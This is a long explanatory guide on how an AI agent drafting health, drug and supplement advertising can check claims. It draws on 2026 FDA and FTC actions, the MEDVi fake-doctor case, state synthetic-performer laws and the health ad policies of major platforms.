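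The letter about Tremfya, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, turned on a denominator. Johnson & Johnson's television advertisement said that about "1 out of 2 patients were in clinical remission at 1 year". The figure came from a study that admitted only people who had already responded after 12 weeks of treatment. About 38% to 39% had not responded, Covington & Burling explain in their summary of the letter. If half of the remaining 61% or so reached remission, that is only about 31% of the people who started:

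0.5 × 0.61 ≈ 0.31

This is a rough estimate, since some of those who didn't respond at first might have improved later. An agent should have checked which group "half" referred to and looked for the number of people who began treatment, because someone deciding whether to start Tremfya needs a figure for people who start it.

The second letter was about an online video for Ozempic, in which one actor plays Ozempic and another plays "other GLP-1s". GLP-1 drugs imitate a hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite. A third man, reading from a card about adults with type 2 diabetes, calls Ozempic "the GLP-1 with the most FDA-approved uses".

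The FDA objected that the opening implies every adult with type 2 diabetes could benefit from all of those uses. Two of them apply only to people who also have heart disease or chronic kidney disease. The full indications appeared on screen later, but the agency didn't think they corrected the impression from the opening. It also thought the video presented Ozempic as superior to its rivals, although the trials behind the heart and kidney uses had compared it with a placebo. It cited the Ozempic actor's bright orange shirt, the other actor's dull gray one and a joke in which the rival can only offer a bird call. The logo and closing jingle also played before the risk information, so viewers could think the advertisement was over.

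An agent could have found the first problem by listing the eligible patients next to each approved use. It could have found the second by noting that no trial cited for those uses included a rival drug, and fixed it by removing anything that ranked the two characters. It would have needed the storyboard as well as the script, because the script doesn't mention the shirts.

The third letter concerned a television advertisement that called the Wegovy pill "the first and only FDA approved GLP-1 weight loss pill" and included the lines "Now you can live lighter by losing weight" and "It's a way forward." According to the FDA, the advertisement implied that the pill works better or is safer than other GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, although its trial had compared it only with a placebo. The agency also found that the advertisement implied the pill would bring emotional relief and direction in life.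 The on-screen risk text included information that the matching narration left out, which broke the rule on presenting risks in sound and text together.

The FDA's interpretation of "live lighter" is debatable. Many viewers would take it as a pun about weight, and the letter cites no survey showing that they'd expect anything more. But "now you can" comes right after a claim to be the first pill, which suggests that people couldn't achieve the result before. An agent should flag that combination and offer a plainer line, such as "Wegovy is now available as a pill." It should also recheck words like "first" and "only" before every campaign. The Lucemyra website described the drug as the only one of its kind with FDA approval, although the agency had approved other versions of the same drug.

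### Why compounded weight-loss drugs became the main test

Compounded versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the ingredient in the weight-loss drug Zepbound, became popular while the approved brands were in short supply. During a shortage, pharmacies have more freedom to make copies. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage in February 2025. Since then, an ordinary pharmacy generally may not make what is essentially a copy of these drugs regularly or in large amounts. It can still make an altered version, such as one without an ingredient that causes an allergy, if a prescriber has determined that the change will make a significant difference for a particular patient.

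Many telehealth companies kept selling compounded versions online. Their advertisements are hard for an agent to get right because the easiest way to sell the product is to compare it with a famous brand, and the FDA objects to that comparison. The FDA sent more than 30 warning letters about these drugs in March 2026, calling them a second wave after those of September 2025. Hims & Hers, one of the larger companies, briefly offered a compounded version of the Wegovy pill, but the FDA pushed back and Wegovy's maker, Novo Nordisk, sued, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk's Wegovy pill ad 'misleading', says FDA*.

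The letters about compounded drugs rest on section 502(bb) of the federal drug law, which makes a compounded drug misbranded if its advertising or promotion is "false or misleading in any particular". The letters about Ozempic and Wegovy rest on the statute behind 21 CFR 202.1, which places its duties on a drug's "manufacturer, packer, or distributor". A telehealth company that only connects patients with pharmacies might argue that it is none of these, but section 502(bb) has no such limit.

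The FDA applied this section to a telehealth seller in the February 2026 warning letter *Join Josie MARCS-CMS 717986* (2026). The company's website said its compounded semaglutide had "the same active ingredient found in the FDA-approved brand Wegovy". According to the agency, this implied that the FDA had approved the product or evaluated its safety and effectiveness, which it had not. The pictured product label also had the name "Join Josie" on it, suggesting that the company compounded the drugs when it didn't.

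The agency raised the second problem again in June in *OrderlyMeds LLC dba OrderlyMeds MARCS-CMS 728291* (2026), this time because of a logo on the pictured label. The company also stated on its website that its drugs came from an "FDA-licensed pharmacy", though no such license exists. Some large compounders, called outsourcing facilities, register with the FDA, but registration doesn't mean the agency has approved the facility or its drugs.

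"FDA-licensed pharmacy" is false, so an agent can always reject it. "Same active ingredient" is harder to judge because it may be literally true. Join Josie's letter doesn't dispute that the ingredient is the same or cite evidence about how consumers understood the phrase. A seller could argue that the First Amendment protects truthful statements about ingredients. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on advertising particular compounded drugs. The government therefore can't ban these advertisements altogether, but the decision doesn't protect misleading ones.

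The FDA's interpretation seems reasonable when the phrase appears in a sales pitch. A buyer has little reason to care about Wegovy's ingredient except as a sign that the cheaper product is as safe and effective. Two products with the same active ingredient can differ in strength, purity, sterility and other ingredients, and the FDA hasn't checked any of these for the compounded one. An agent should leave the phrase out.

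### Rewriting a compounded semaglutide advertisement

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional telehealth company, asks an agent to polish this advertisement for its website. The text appears beside a picture of a vial with Larkfield's logo on the label.

> Larkfield Semaglutide. The same active ingredient as Wegovy, at half the price. Clinically proven to help you lose 15% of your body weight. Safe weekly shots from an FDA-licensed pharmacy. Get your prescription today.

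The agent should first establish whether the product is lawful. It should ask which pharmacy makes the drug, how that version differs from Wegovy, and how prescribers decide that a patient needs the difference. A pharmacy lawyer or another qualified person should review the answers. If Larkfield sends everyone a routine copy of Wegovy, the agent should refuse to advertise the drug. It could still write about consultations that don't lead patients to the drug.

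Suppose the reviewer is satisfied. The agent can then go through the advertisement line by line.

| Original | Problem | Facts the agent must obtain | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larkfield Semaglutide" | Suggests that Larkfield makes the drug | The name of the compounding pharmacy, confirmed from a dispensed label | The drug's generic name and the pharmacy's name |
| "The same active ingredient as Wegovy" | Implies FDA approval or evaluation | The exact ingredient, its strength and everything else in the vial | "Compounded semaglutide injection", with no comparison |
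| "at half the price" | Repeats the comparison and may leave out fees | The full monthly cost at every dose | The total price and what it includes |
| "Clinically proven to help you lose 15% of your body weight" | Uses a result from a different product | Any human trial of this formulation | None, unless there is a suitable trial |
| "Safe weekly shots" | Conceals serious risks | Current risk information, approved by a doctor or pharmacist | A statement of the main risks |
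| "FDA-licensed pharmacy" | Refers to a license that doesn't exist | The pharmacy's state license and its current status | The state that licensed it |
| "Get your prescription today" | Suggests that everyone qualifies | How clinicians screen patients, and in which states | A statement that a clinician decides |
| Vial with Larkfield's logo | Names the wrong maker | A photograph of the label that patients receive | That photograph, or no product picture |

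The weight-loss figure comes from a 68-week trial of Wegovy, in which everyone received advice on diet and exercise and people on placebo also lost about 2% of their weight. Larkfield can't use that result to advertise a product with a different formulation, for the same reasons that apply to supplements. The agent also has to check which form of semaglutide the product contains. Some compounders have used salt forms, which the FDA considers different active ingredients, so the original headline might have been false as well as misleading.

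The agent needs a dated source for a drug's risks, because they change. On November 9, 2026, the FDA required new labeling for GLP-1 drugs about a possible increased risk of NAION, a rare eye condition that can damage sight (FDA, 2026). An agent that reused a risk statement from October would omit this risk.

With invented answers from Larkfield, the new version might read:

> We offer online consultations about weight management. A clinician licensed in your state will review your health history and discuss your options. Not everyone will receive a prescription. For some patients, a clinician may prescribe compounded semaglutide injection, which is prepared by Millbrook Pharmacy, licensed in Ohio. The FDA has not approved this drug or reviewed its safety, effectiveness or quality. If you are prescribed it, the price is $199 a month at every dose, including the consultation, medication and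 shipping. Semaglutide can cause serious side effects, including possible thyroid tumors, inflammation of the pancreas and a rare eye condition that can damage sight. Do not use it if you or a family member has had medullary thyroid cancer, or if you have multiple endocrine neoplasia type 2. Read the full risk information before you decide.

The last sentence would link to complete risk information that a doctor or pharmacist had approved. That person should also approve the short version, since it mentions only some of the risks. The statement about FDA approval appears in the same paragraph and type size as the drug's name.

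The new version still implies that Larkfield's product helps people lose weight, because it mentions semaglutide in an advertisement about weight. A qualified person has to judge whether the evidence on semaglutide applies to Millbrook's formulation. If it doesn't, Larkfield should drop the mention of semaglutide and advertise only the consultation. The agent can draft that version now, so that Larkfield has something to run while it waits for the judgment.

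### Why a disclaimer would not rescue the first draft

Larkfield's original would still mislead many readers if the company added "Compounded drugs are not FDA-approved" at the bottom, as it may prefer to do. The sentence is true, and the rewrite includes a fuller version. In the original, though, readers would see it after a headline that says they are getting Wegovy for less, and many would conclude that the product lacks only some paperwork.

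The disclaimer also leaves the other errors in place. It contradicts the suggestion of FDA oversight in "FDA-licensed pharmacy," but readers still aren't told that no such license exists, who made the drug, whether the 15% result applies to it, or what the side effects are.

The FDA repeatedly rejected this kind of fix in 2026. Besides rejecting Ozempic's on-screen indications, it found that a "Post hoc analysis" footnote didn't correct claims that the migraine drug Vyepti could give patients "100% migraine freedom". The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory reviews these letters in *Don't Stop Me Now* and concludes that fine print won't correct a misleading net impression.

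The rewrite has a prominent warning because one helps in an advertisement that is otherwise accurate. Larkfield's lawyers might point out that in the 2002 case, the Supreme Court suggested warning labels as a less restrictive alternative to banning advertisements, but the Court didn't hold that a warning lets a seller keep a false statement beside it.

Millbrook's state license would be a better replacement for "FDA-licensed" than "FDA-registered", even if Millbrook were a registered outsourcing facility. "FDA-registered" would then be true, but readers might take it for approval. The FDA objected for that reason in May 2026 when the device maker Skytron mentioned its registration in a brochure.

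Finally, Larkfield's design software could undo the agent's work by adding the logo to a drug label. Many companies give image models a brand kit with instructions to put the logo on every product. For a compounded drug, that default would recreate the labeling problem in the Join Josie and OrderlyMeds letters. The operator should turn it off for drug labels, and the agent should check the finished page for the logo again.

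## Testimonials, doctors and images made by AI

A picture of a person can make a health claim with hardly any words. If a seller captions a photograph "Maria, 54, sleeps through the night", viewers will believe that a customer called Maria took the product and slept better. If an image model generated Maria, that customer doesn't exist and the caption is false, even if the agent wrote the rest of the advertisement carefully. A man in a white coat suggests that a doctor has judged the product. A before-and-after pair shows the size of a result and implies that other buyers can expect something similar.

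According to MediaPost, The New York Times reported in July 2026 that it had found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. Many of the advertisements targeted middle-aged and older women on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, as 星島日報's *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (2026) also reported.

### Federal rules on endorsements and fake reviews

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies the general law on deception to testimonials. They don't have the force of a regulation, so the FTC still has to prove that a particular advertisement was deceptive. Since the 2023 revision, an "endorser" can be anyone who appears to be an individual. The law firm Ward and Smith, in *The #AD Vantage Point*, takes this to include virtual and fabricated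 endorsers.

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. It also can't make a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. A supplement seller who reprints a customer's statement that a capsule reversed her diabetes has made a disease claim, even if the customer sincerely believes it.

An expert endorser must have the expertise that the advertisement attributes to them and must have used it to evaluate the product. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a doctor who has read only customers' letters or a study in rodents promises that a drug will safely lower cholesterol by 50 points. Both the doctor and the advertiser would be liable. A doctor generated by AI has no qualifications and has evaluated nothing, and the advertiser alone would be liable.

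The FTC also has a binding rule on fake reviews, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on October 21, 2024. Under the rule, a business may not create a consumer testimonial that misrepresents whether the person exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also may not spread such a testimonial about its own products if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. A testimonial can include a name or likeness, so the captioned picture of Maria would probably count.

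The rule allows the FTC to seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from businesses that knowingly break it. Consumers can't sue under it, according to the FTC's answers to businesses. The agency can also start with a warning letter, and its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* gives the recipient five business days to name the person responsible for its review policies and describe how it plans to comply.

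The rule covers testimonials by consumers and celebrities, so it applies less clearly to invented doctors than to invented customers. A fake doctor who claims to take the capsules every night is also posing as a consumer. One who only recommends them may fall outside the rule, but the FTC could still treat the advertisement as deceptive under the general law it enforces.

An agent can break the rule even when the customers are real, for example by drafting five-star reviews, at a seller's request, for buyers to post under their own names. According to an article in National Law Review, a business shouldn't supply the text of a testimonial unless it has a reasonable basis for believing that the text is true of that customer's experience. The agent can instead send each buyer open questions, such as "What did you notice, if anything?"

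The FTC has acted against fake patient testimonials in telehealth without a law about AI. In July 2025 it accused NextMed, which sold weight-loss programs involving drugs such as Wegovy, of using fake testimonials and making unsupported claims about clients' weight loss. The company allegedly used stock images and testimonials from people who had never used its services, according to MyChesCo's *Telehealth Weight-Loss Provider NextMed Hit With FTC Crackdown*. The FTC's final order requires NextMed and its two principals to pay $150,000. They must also have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about typical results, and they may not misrepresent reviews as coming from real customers.

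### State laws and the industry's self-regulator

A New York law that took effect on June 9, 2026 requires anyone who produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose that it contains a synthetic performer, if they actually know that it does. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real one. It exempts audio advertisements. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

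The knowledge requirement could protect an advertiser whose software added a face without permission. That defense is harder to use if the agent logged the new image or a reviewer approved it.

California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms such as "M.D." in the AI's advertising or functions to imply that a licensed clinician is providing the advice. State licensing boards enforce the law. It most clearly covers a chatbot called "Dr. Ana" that answers health questions. It less clearly applies to a prerecorded video of an invented doctor selling supplements, although California already prohibited people from falsely claiming to be physicians.

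A seller could comply with New York's law by labeling Maria as AI-generated and still deceive people about the capsules. Viewers would learn from the label that Maria isn't real, but they may still conclude that people who take the capsules sleep through the night.

The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, has focused on what an AI persona could honestly claim. Its vice president has pointed out that such a persona can't have used a product. That applies even to a virtual influencer whose followers all know it's virtual. The character could accurately say that each capsule contains 3 mg of melatonin, but "I fall asleep faster now" would describe something that never happened. The division can't fine advertisers, but it recommends changes and can refer advertisers to the FTC if they refuse to take part or comply.

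### The MEDVi case

MEDVi markets compounded weight-loss drugs and other treatments online, while outside companies supply the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. On April 2, 2026, The New York Times profiled it as a business with two full-time employees and projected 2026 sales of $1.8 billion. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had built it with AI tools including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. After the profile appeared, online critics and other journalists raised two problems the Times hadn't mentioned: an FDA warning letter about the company's drugs, and a large number of advertisements featuring doctors who didn't seem to exist.

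The FDA had sent the letter on February 20, one of a batch to telehealth companies. As in the Join Josie letter, the agency objected that the website, here medvi.io, falsely presented the seller as the compounder and claimed the "same active ingredient" as Wegovy, Ozempic, Mounjaro and Zepbound. By Buntz's account, the letter did not accuse the company of inventing doctors or patients.

In May 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that MEDVi's website used AI-generated patients and before-and-after pictures. The before-and-after pictures were weight-loss photographs that had been online for years, with the faces swapped. An osteopath listed on the site told Futurism that he had no association with the company. Gallagher later acknowledged to the Times that the original site had used AI-generated photographs and swapped faces.

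On April 3, 2026, Buntz searched Meta's public ad library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active ads. Many ran under the names of doctors who appeared to be invented. The page for "Dr. Robert Whitworth" promoted an erectile dysfunction product and gave an address that doesn't seem to exist, and Facebook listed the page as an "Entertainment website". Another persona was called "Professor Albust Dongledore". Several of these doctors delivered identical scripts. Business Insider found other profiles with garbled text and watermarks from Google's Gemini, including one linked to a clothing store in the Republic of Congo. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) reports an allegation that there were more than 800 doctor accounts on Facebook.

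Affiliates, outside marketers who earn money by sending customers to a company, may have made some of these advertisements. Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates were responsible for "maybe 30%" of MEDVi's advertising. The newsletter Health API Guy described a court dispute in which one affiliate had sent MEDVi two invoices in September totaling about $1.06 million. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 accuses MEDVi of benefiting from affiliates' spam emails, including one with the subject line "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic". The court has not established whether that accusation is true.

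In a statement on April 8, MEDVi blamed an affiliate for the claims the FDA had cited. It said the affiliate ran medvi.io, that MEDVi's own address was medvi.org and that the company had never received a letter from the FDA. MEDVi also said it had only recently become aware of advertisements with "potentially AI-generated medical practitioners" and had since prohibited them.

There are good reasons to doubt the first part of this reply. The FDA addressed the letter to MEDVi, LLC and used a MEDVi email address. Harrison Dupré notes in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that when Futurism first looked at medvi.io, the site had no affiliate notice and gave a medvi.org address for inquiries. When the FDA reviewed medvi.io in December 2025, medvi.org showed the same MEDVi-branded bottles. The company didn't answer Harrison Dupré's questions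 about who the affiliate was or when it took over the site. An affiliate may have been running medvi.io by then, but that wouldn't explain the bottles on MEDVi's own site.

The reply about the doctors is also hard to reconcile with Gallagher's earlier comments. By April 3 he was already defending the practice online, comparing the AI doctors to stock photographs. He also argued that actors have long played doctors in ads and that MEDVi's site had proper disclaimers, according to EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026).

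The comparison with stock photographs has some merit, since a telehealth company can probably show an unnamed model in a white coat beside a description of consultations that real clinicians conduct. But "Dr. Robert Whitworth" had a name, a title and a product to recommend, so viewers would think that a particular doctor had endorsed it. The disclaimer at the bottom of MEDVi's website stated that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". Someone watching a video on Facebook wouldn't see it, and "may be" wouldn't tell them whether this doctor was real.

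As of early December 2026, neither the FDA nor the FTC appears to have taken public action against MEDVi over the AI-made doctors and patients. Thirty-five state attorneys general had already written to Meta in December 2025 to complain about the wider use of deceptive AI-generated before-and-after pictures in weight-loss advertisements.

If the FTC brought a case, blaming affiliates might be a weak defense. Under the fake-review rule, the agency could argue that a company with thousands of advertisements in a public ad library should have known what they contained. An operator can run the same search Buntz did. It should also require affiliates to use approved advertisements, and it should check the names of the pages that publish them, since "Dr." in an account name is a claim even if the copy doesn't mention a doctor.

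### Supplement and weight-loss-app advertisements in October 2026

Andrew reported in October 2026 that Resilia, the supplement company behind the garlic cartoon described earlier, had launched more than 8,000 advertisements on Google in about a year and a half. About 7,000 of them appeared on YouTube. The company also had roughly 480 on Meta. In one cartoon, a woman in her fifties transforms her body after her husband cheats on her. In another, Greek and Italian women on a cruise stay slim although they eat more than anyone else. The cartoons direct viewers to garlic or oregano oil.

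Viewers are unlikely to mistake a singing cartoon for a real customer. The Endorsement Guides give the example of two shoppers discussing a detergent in an obviously fictional scene, which the FTC does not consider an endorsement. The seller still needs evidence for the claims viewers take from the ad. If they conclude that oregano oil causes weight loss, the seller needs a suitable trial of oregano oil, whether the character is a cartoon or a real woman.

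*GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes more realistic images found on TikTok. An account called WellWithHer posted pictures of crying women with first-person stories about hiding their weight-loss injections. In one, a woman weeps in bed after her sister sends a supportive text. Below the text is a reminder from an app called Enzo to take her next dose.

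These posts promote a tracking app, but they also contain claims about the drugs. In another post, a daughter who has found her mother's medicine in the fridge writes that her mother has been "way less tired lately". An agent that checked only for claims about the app would miss that claim. The daughter's message is also a testimonial from a second invented person, so labeling only the woman's face as AI-generated would still leave viewers thinking the family and the texts were real.

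### Sorting requests for people and pictures

The agent should ask what viewers would believe about the person, and then about the product. Disclosure can often correct a false belief about the person, but the agent needs evidence for whatever viewers would believe about the product.

| Request | What is allowed | What disclosure can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled illustration | A scene or diagram that shows no unsupported result | The belief that the scene or person is real | An exaggerated picture of what the product does |
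| Actor's dramatization | A real customer's account, or an obviously fictional scene | The belief that the actor is the customer | An unsupported claim in the script |
| Real customer's atypical result | The true account, beside the result that people generally get | The expectation of the same result | Missing evidence that the product works, or a disease claim for a supplement |
| Invented customer | No testimonial. The company can make supported claims in its own voice. | The belief that the person exists | The absence of any experience to report |
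| Invented physician | No endorsement. A real, qualified doctor can evaluate the product. | The belief that the person exists | The absence of a medical judgment |

A disclosure has to be hard to miss and easy to understand. If a video makes a claim in both sound and pictures, the disclosure should generally appear in both. When an actor reads a real customer's words, the label "Actor portrayal of a customer's experience" should appear while the actor speaks. If the performer is synthetic, the label should state that AI generated the person, because "actor" would be wrong.

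The agent should treat before-and-after pictures more strictly than other illustrations. An AI-generated pair shows a particular amount of weight loss even if it is labeled "for illustration only." The agent should use real photographs of a consenting customer and keep the originals. It shouldn't pass them through an image model, because even a request to "improve the lighting" could produce smoother skin or a narrower waist. It can crop both pictures in the same way, since that doesn't change the result they show.

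A real customer's result takes the most work. Suppose a customer of the creatine maker from earlier increased his leg strength by 60% in 12 weeks. In the company's trials, people who took creatine gained 23% on average and people on placebo gained 15%, because both groups lifted weights. "Results not typical" would be true, but it wouldn't tell buyers what to expect. The agent could write:

> "My legs are 60% stronger after 12 weeks." – Daniel, who lifts weights three times a week. In our trials, people who trained and took creatine got 23% stronger on average, compared with 15% for people who trained without it.

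The second average matters because most of the gain comes from training. The agent would also need proof that Daniel is a customer, his permission, and a record of how he measured his strength and of any payment or free product he received. The advertisement would have to disclose the payment or product if viewers wouldn't expect it. The agent can shorten his review as long as the meaning stays the same. If he wrote "I'm 60% stronger, mostly thanks to my new trainer", the agent can't quote only "I'm 60% stronger".

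Disclosing that a person is invented rarely makes their testimonial worth using. A seller could put "AI-generated character, not a customer" across the whole of Maria's picture and perhaps avoid misleading anyone about her existence. But the only purpose left for her statement that she sleeps through the night would be to suggest that the capsules work. If the company has evidence that they do, it can make that claim directly.

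The agent shouldn't invent a doctor either. Suppose the seller of the sleep supplement whose trial failed asks for a video of "Dr. Elena Ruiz, sleep specialist", who recommends it to all her patients. The agent should decline to create her and explain that no doctor has made the recommendation. It shouldn't offer an unnamed woman in a white coat instead, because viewers would still conclude that a medical professional endorses the supplement. It could offer a picture of the bottle on a bedside table, with the ingredients and the price. If the seller later finds a real sleep specialist, the agent should send her the full trial report before drafting an endorsement, which she may well refuse to give.

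## Checking the rules of the platform and the country

Platforms reject some ads that American law allows. The FDA lets supplement sellers link calcium with a lower risk of osteoporosis, but as of January 2026, Amazon's *7.0 Restricted Content, Products and Services* prohibited ads from claiming that a supplement can treat, cure or reduce the risk of a disease.

A platform may also allow a claim that the law prohibits. Meta's *Health and Wellness*, an undated policy, prohibits claims to cure, heal or eliminate diabetes and ten other conditions, but exempts claims about treating or managing their symptoms. An advertisement saying that a cinnamon capsule "helps manage the symptoms of diabetes" would satisfy that rule, but the claim would still make the capsule an unapproved drug. An agent therefore can't treat a platform's approval as evidence that an advertisement is lawful.

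### What five platforms allow

Drug advertisers often need permission before a platform will consider their copy. In the United States, Google's *Healthcare and medicines* (undated, as it stood in May 2026) requires online pharmacies to hold accreditation from LegitScript, a private certification company, or from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. Telehealth companies need LegitScript certification, and both kinds of company must then apply to Google. Meta's *Drugs and Pharmaceuticals* (undated) requires LegitScript certification from pharmacies and telehealth companies that promote prescription drugs, while manufacturers can choose Meta's own review instead.

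TikTok spreads its rules over several pages, and an agent that read only one could get the wrong answer. *Healthcare and Pharmaceuticals*, last updated in December 2025, allows prescription drug ads in the United States with proof of approval. But *Weight Management and Body Image*, from September 2025, bans ads for weight-loss injections there and in dozens of other countries. The December page also bans most cosmetic surgery ads in the United States, although *Update to Cosmetic Surgery Policy (March 2026)* now allows them from advertisers with permission.

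OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, govern advertising in ChatGPT. The table compares the five companies' health policies for ads shown in the United States.

| | Google | Meta | TikTok | Amazon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | Certification for manufacturers, pharmacies and telehealth companies | LegitScript, or Meta's review for manufacturers | Proof of approval | Only for uses the FDA has approved | Not on the list of eligible categories |
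| Telehealth | LegitScript and Google certification | No permission needed for general services | No separate rule | Only on sites outside Amazon | Not on the list |
| Supplements | No disease claims or claims to match a drug | No claims to cure the listed diseases | No separate rule | No disease claims | Case-by-case approval |
| Weight loss | No hCG (a hormone) for weight loss | No insults about appearance or close-ups of pinched fat | No injections or fat-burning pills | No fat burners, and no promise of two pounds or more a week | No diet pills |
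| Before-and-after images | No separate rule | Allowed for cosmetic procedures | Not for cosmetic surgery | Not for hair growth | No separate rule |
| Minimum age of audience | No general limit | 18 for drugs, supplements and weight loss | 18 for drugs and weight-loss claims | No general limit | No ads to users it believes are under 18 |
| Landing page | No unapproved products | No separate rule | Weight-loss rules apply | No online sale of prescription drugs | Must match the ad and follow the same rules |

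"No separate rule" doesn't mean that anything is allowed, since platforms also have general rules against misleading ads.

Larkfield, the invented telehealth company, would struggle to place even its corrected ad for compounded semaglutide. TikTok bans ads for weight-loss injections. Amazon accepts ads only for medicines that the local regulator has approved for the condition, and OpenAI excludes unapproved medical products. Google might reject the ad because it prohibits marketing that implies an unapproved product is safe or effective for treating a disease. Meta could accept it if Larkfield had LegitScript certification and Meta's authorization. The version that advertises only consultations would be easier to place, because Meta lets companies promote telehealth in general without authorization.

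Google also refuses products that have been "subject to any government or regulatory action or warning". Read literally, this rule would keep "Diabetic Advantage" off Google even if its seller removed every mention of diabetes. An agent should therefore search the FDA's published letters for the product's name before planning a Google campaign.

The rules for an ad's audience and keywords are separate from those for its text. According to Google's *Update to Healthcare and Medicines Policy (October 2025)* (2025), advertisers in the United States have been able to use prescription drug names in Google ads without certification since October 2025, but they need certification to target people who search for those names. An agent working for an uncertified advertiser could write acceptable copy and then break the rules by choosing "Ozempic" as a keyword.

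Amazon generally prohibits behavioral targeting for health products. Google's policy, as reproduced in *Restricted drug terms in personalized advertising*, lets companies use Google's predefined audiences for sensitive categories but not audiences they build themselves. These limits make it harder to turn a mild supplement claim into a disease claim by showing it to people with the disease.

### Whether Meta and Google withhold their AI tools

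Fortune (2023) reported that Meta barred health and drug advertisers from its generative AI tools in November 2023, about a month after unveiling them, so that it could develop safeguards. The restriction sounded looser by September 2024, when Meta stated in *Implementing Generative AI API Features for Ads Creative* (Rocha, 2024) that pharmaceutical and health advertisers "may not have immediate access" to every feature.

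Meta's current position is unclear. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, updated on June 16, 2026, explains how to generate text and backgrounds and expand images, and mentions no exclusion for health. But Meta doesn't appear to have announced that it lifted its earlier exclusion.

As of March 2026, Google still withheld some tools from some health advertisers. According to Google's *How to build a Performance Max asset group using generative AI*, its system may refuse to generate material from web pages in "certain categories" of health, which Google doesn't name. (Performance Max is a type of automated campaign.) Google also stops advertisers in "sensitive" fields from generating images with their own prompts, though its examples are sexual and political advertising. An undated Search Engine Journal page lists pharmaceuticals among the fields that receive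 no AI image suggestions.

The agent can request a preview to find out which AI features a particular account may use. Meta's preview shows whether an image is eligible for expansion. Meta makes advertisers responsible for previewing AI-generated material, and an operator that has approved exact wording should usually turn these features off even if they are available. Restrictions on the platforms' own tools offer little protection against bad claims, since a seller can write "reverses diabetes" with another company's model and upload it.

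The platforms' AI labels also don't cover every AI-made ad. Meta labels ads made or substantially edited with its own tools, so an image from another company's model may not get one. The trade site PPC Land reports that since July 2026 Google has let advertisers put AI labels inside image and video ads to help them comply with transparency laws. An advertiser that needs a label under New York's law on synthetic performers should add its own rather than rely on the platform. The health policies of TikTok, Amazon and OpenAI don't settle whether an ad needs an AI label, so the agent should also check their general advertising rules.

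### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they would not appear near topics such as health and mental health. In April it ended its blanket block on ads in conversations that involved medical advice, and in July it clarified which health companies could apply to advertise. The February announcement still contains the original promise, so an agent that found only that page would follow outdated rules.

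OpenAI decides separately who may buy an ad and where the ad may appear. As of November 20, it considers American health advertisers case by case. The eligible categories include dietary supplements, consumer medical devices, dental and vision services, health insurance, hospitals, medical tests and disease-awareness campaigns. Outside the United States, it generally prohibits healthcare ads, even though ChatGPT now shows other ads in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan.

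OpenAI lists supplements among the products that need approval, but elsewhere says that supplements "widely sold through major retailers" may be permitted if the ad makes no medical claims. The owner of Daily Cinnamon should ask for approval rather than guess which rule applies.

Even after approving an advertiser, OpenAI keeps its ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. For example, an ad from an approved maker of blood pressure monitors could appear when someone asks which monitor is easiest to use, but it should not appear when a user writes that her father has just had a stroke and she is frightened. A passing mention of illness doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation, so OpenAI's systems have to assess how central and how personal the illness is.

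SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, collected answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026 and found ads on 28.69% of those it classed as healthcare. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that this doesn't show OpenAI broke its rules. SE Ranking didn't publish the prompts, and someone shopping for a health product isn't necessarily having the kind of personal conversation that the rules protect.

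OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a conversation but doesn't share users' chats, so an advertiser can't see the conversation in which its ad appears. This is a problem for claims whose meaning depends on context. "Supports healthy blood sugar" might appear below an answer about lowering A1C, where many readers would take it as a claim about diabetes. An agent writing ads for ChatGPT should choose copy that stays lawful below any answer, or leave blood sugar out.

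### How well the platforms enforce their rules

There appears to be no public measure of how often any of the five platforms catches a false health claim. The available evidence shows that serious violations get through, but not what share of them do.

Meta ran MEDVi ads featuring apparently invented doctors, but its public ad library leaves out rejected ads, so nobody can use it to calculate how often Meta fails to catch violations. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found ads for illegal drugs running on Facebook and Instagram despite Meta's ban, according to Tech.co's *Investigation*. This is discouraging because selling illegal drugs is a more obvious violation than exaggerating the results of a supplement trial, but the finding doesn't measure how well Meta screens health claims.

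In a better test, researchers would submit both lawful ads and ads with known defects, and count how many of each the platform approved. They would have to stop the defective ads before the public saw them.

OpenAI uses automated systems for most ad reviews, sends some decisions to people and acknowledges that ads that break its rules may still appear. Reviewers can compare an ad with its landing page, but they usually won't have the seller's clinical trial. They might reject "miracle cure" and approve "Fall asleep 20 minutes faster", even though the trial described earlier supports neither claim.

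Penalties vary with the violation. Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account for misusing drug names. If a pharmacy offers prescription drugs without a prescription, Google suspends its account without warning, usually permanently. An agent that publishes without supervision could therefore cause a company to lose its account suddenly.

### The country check

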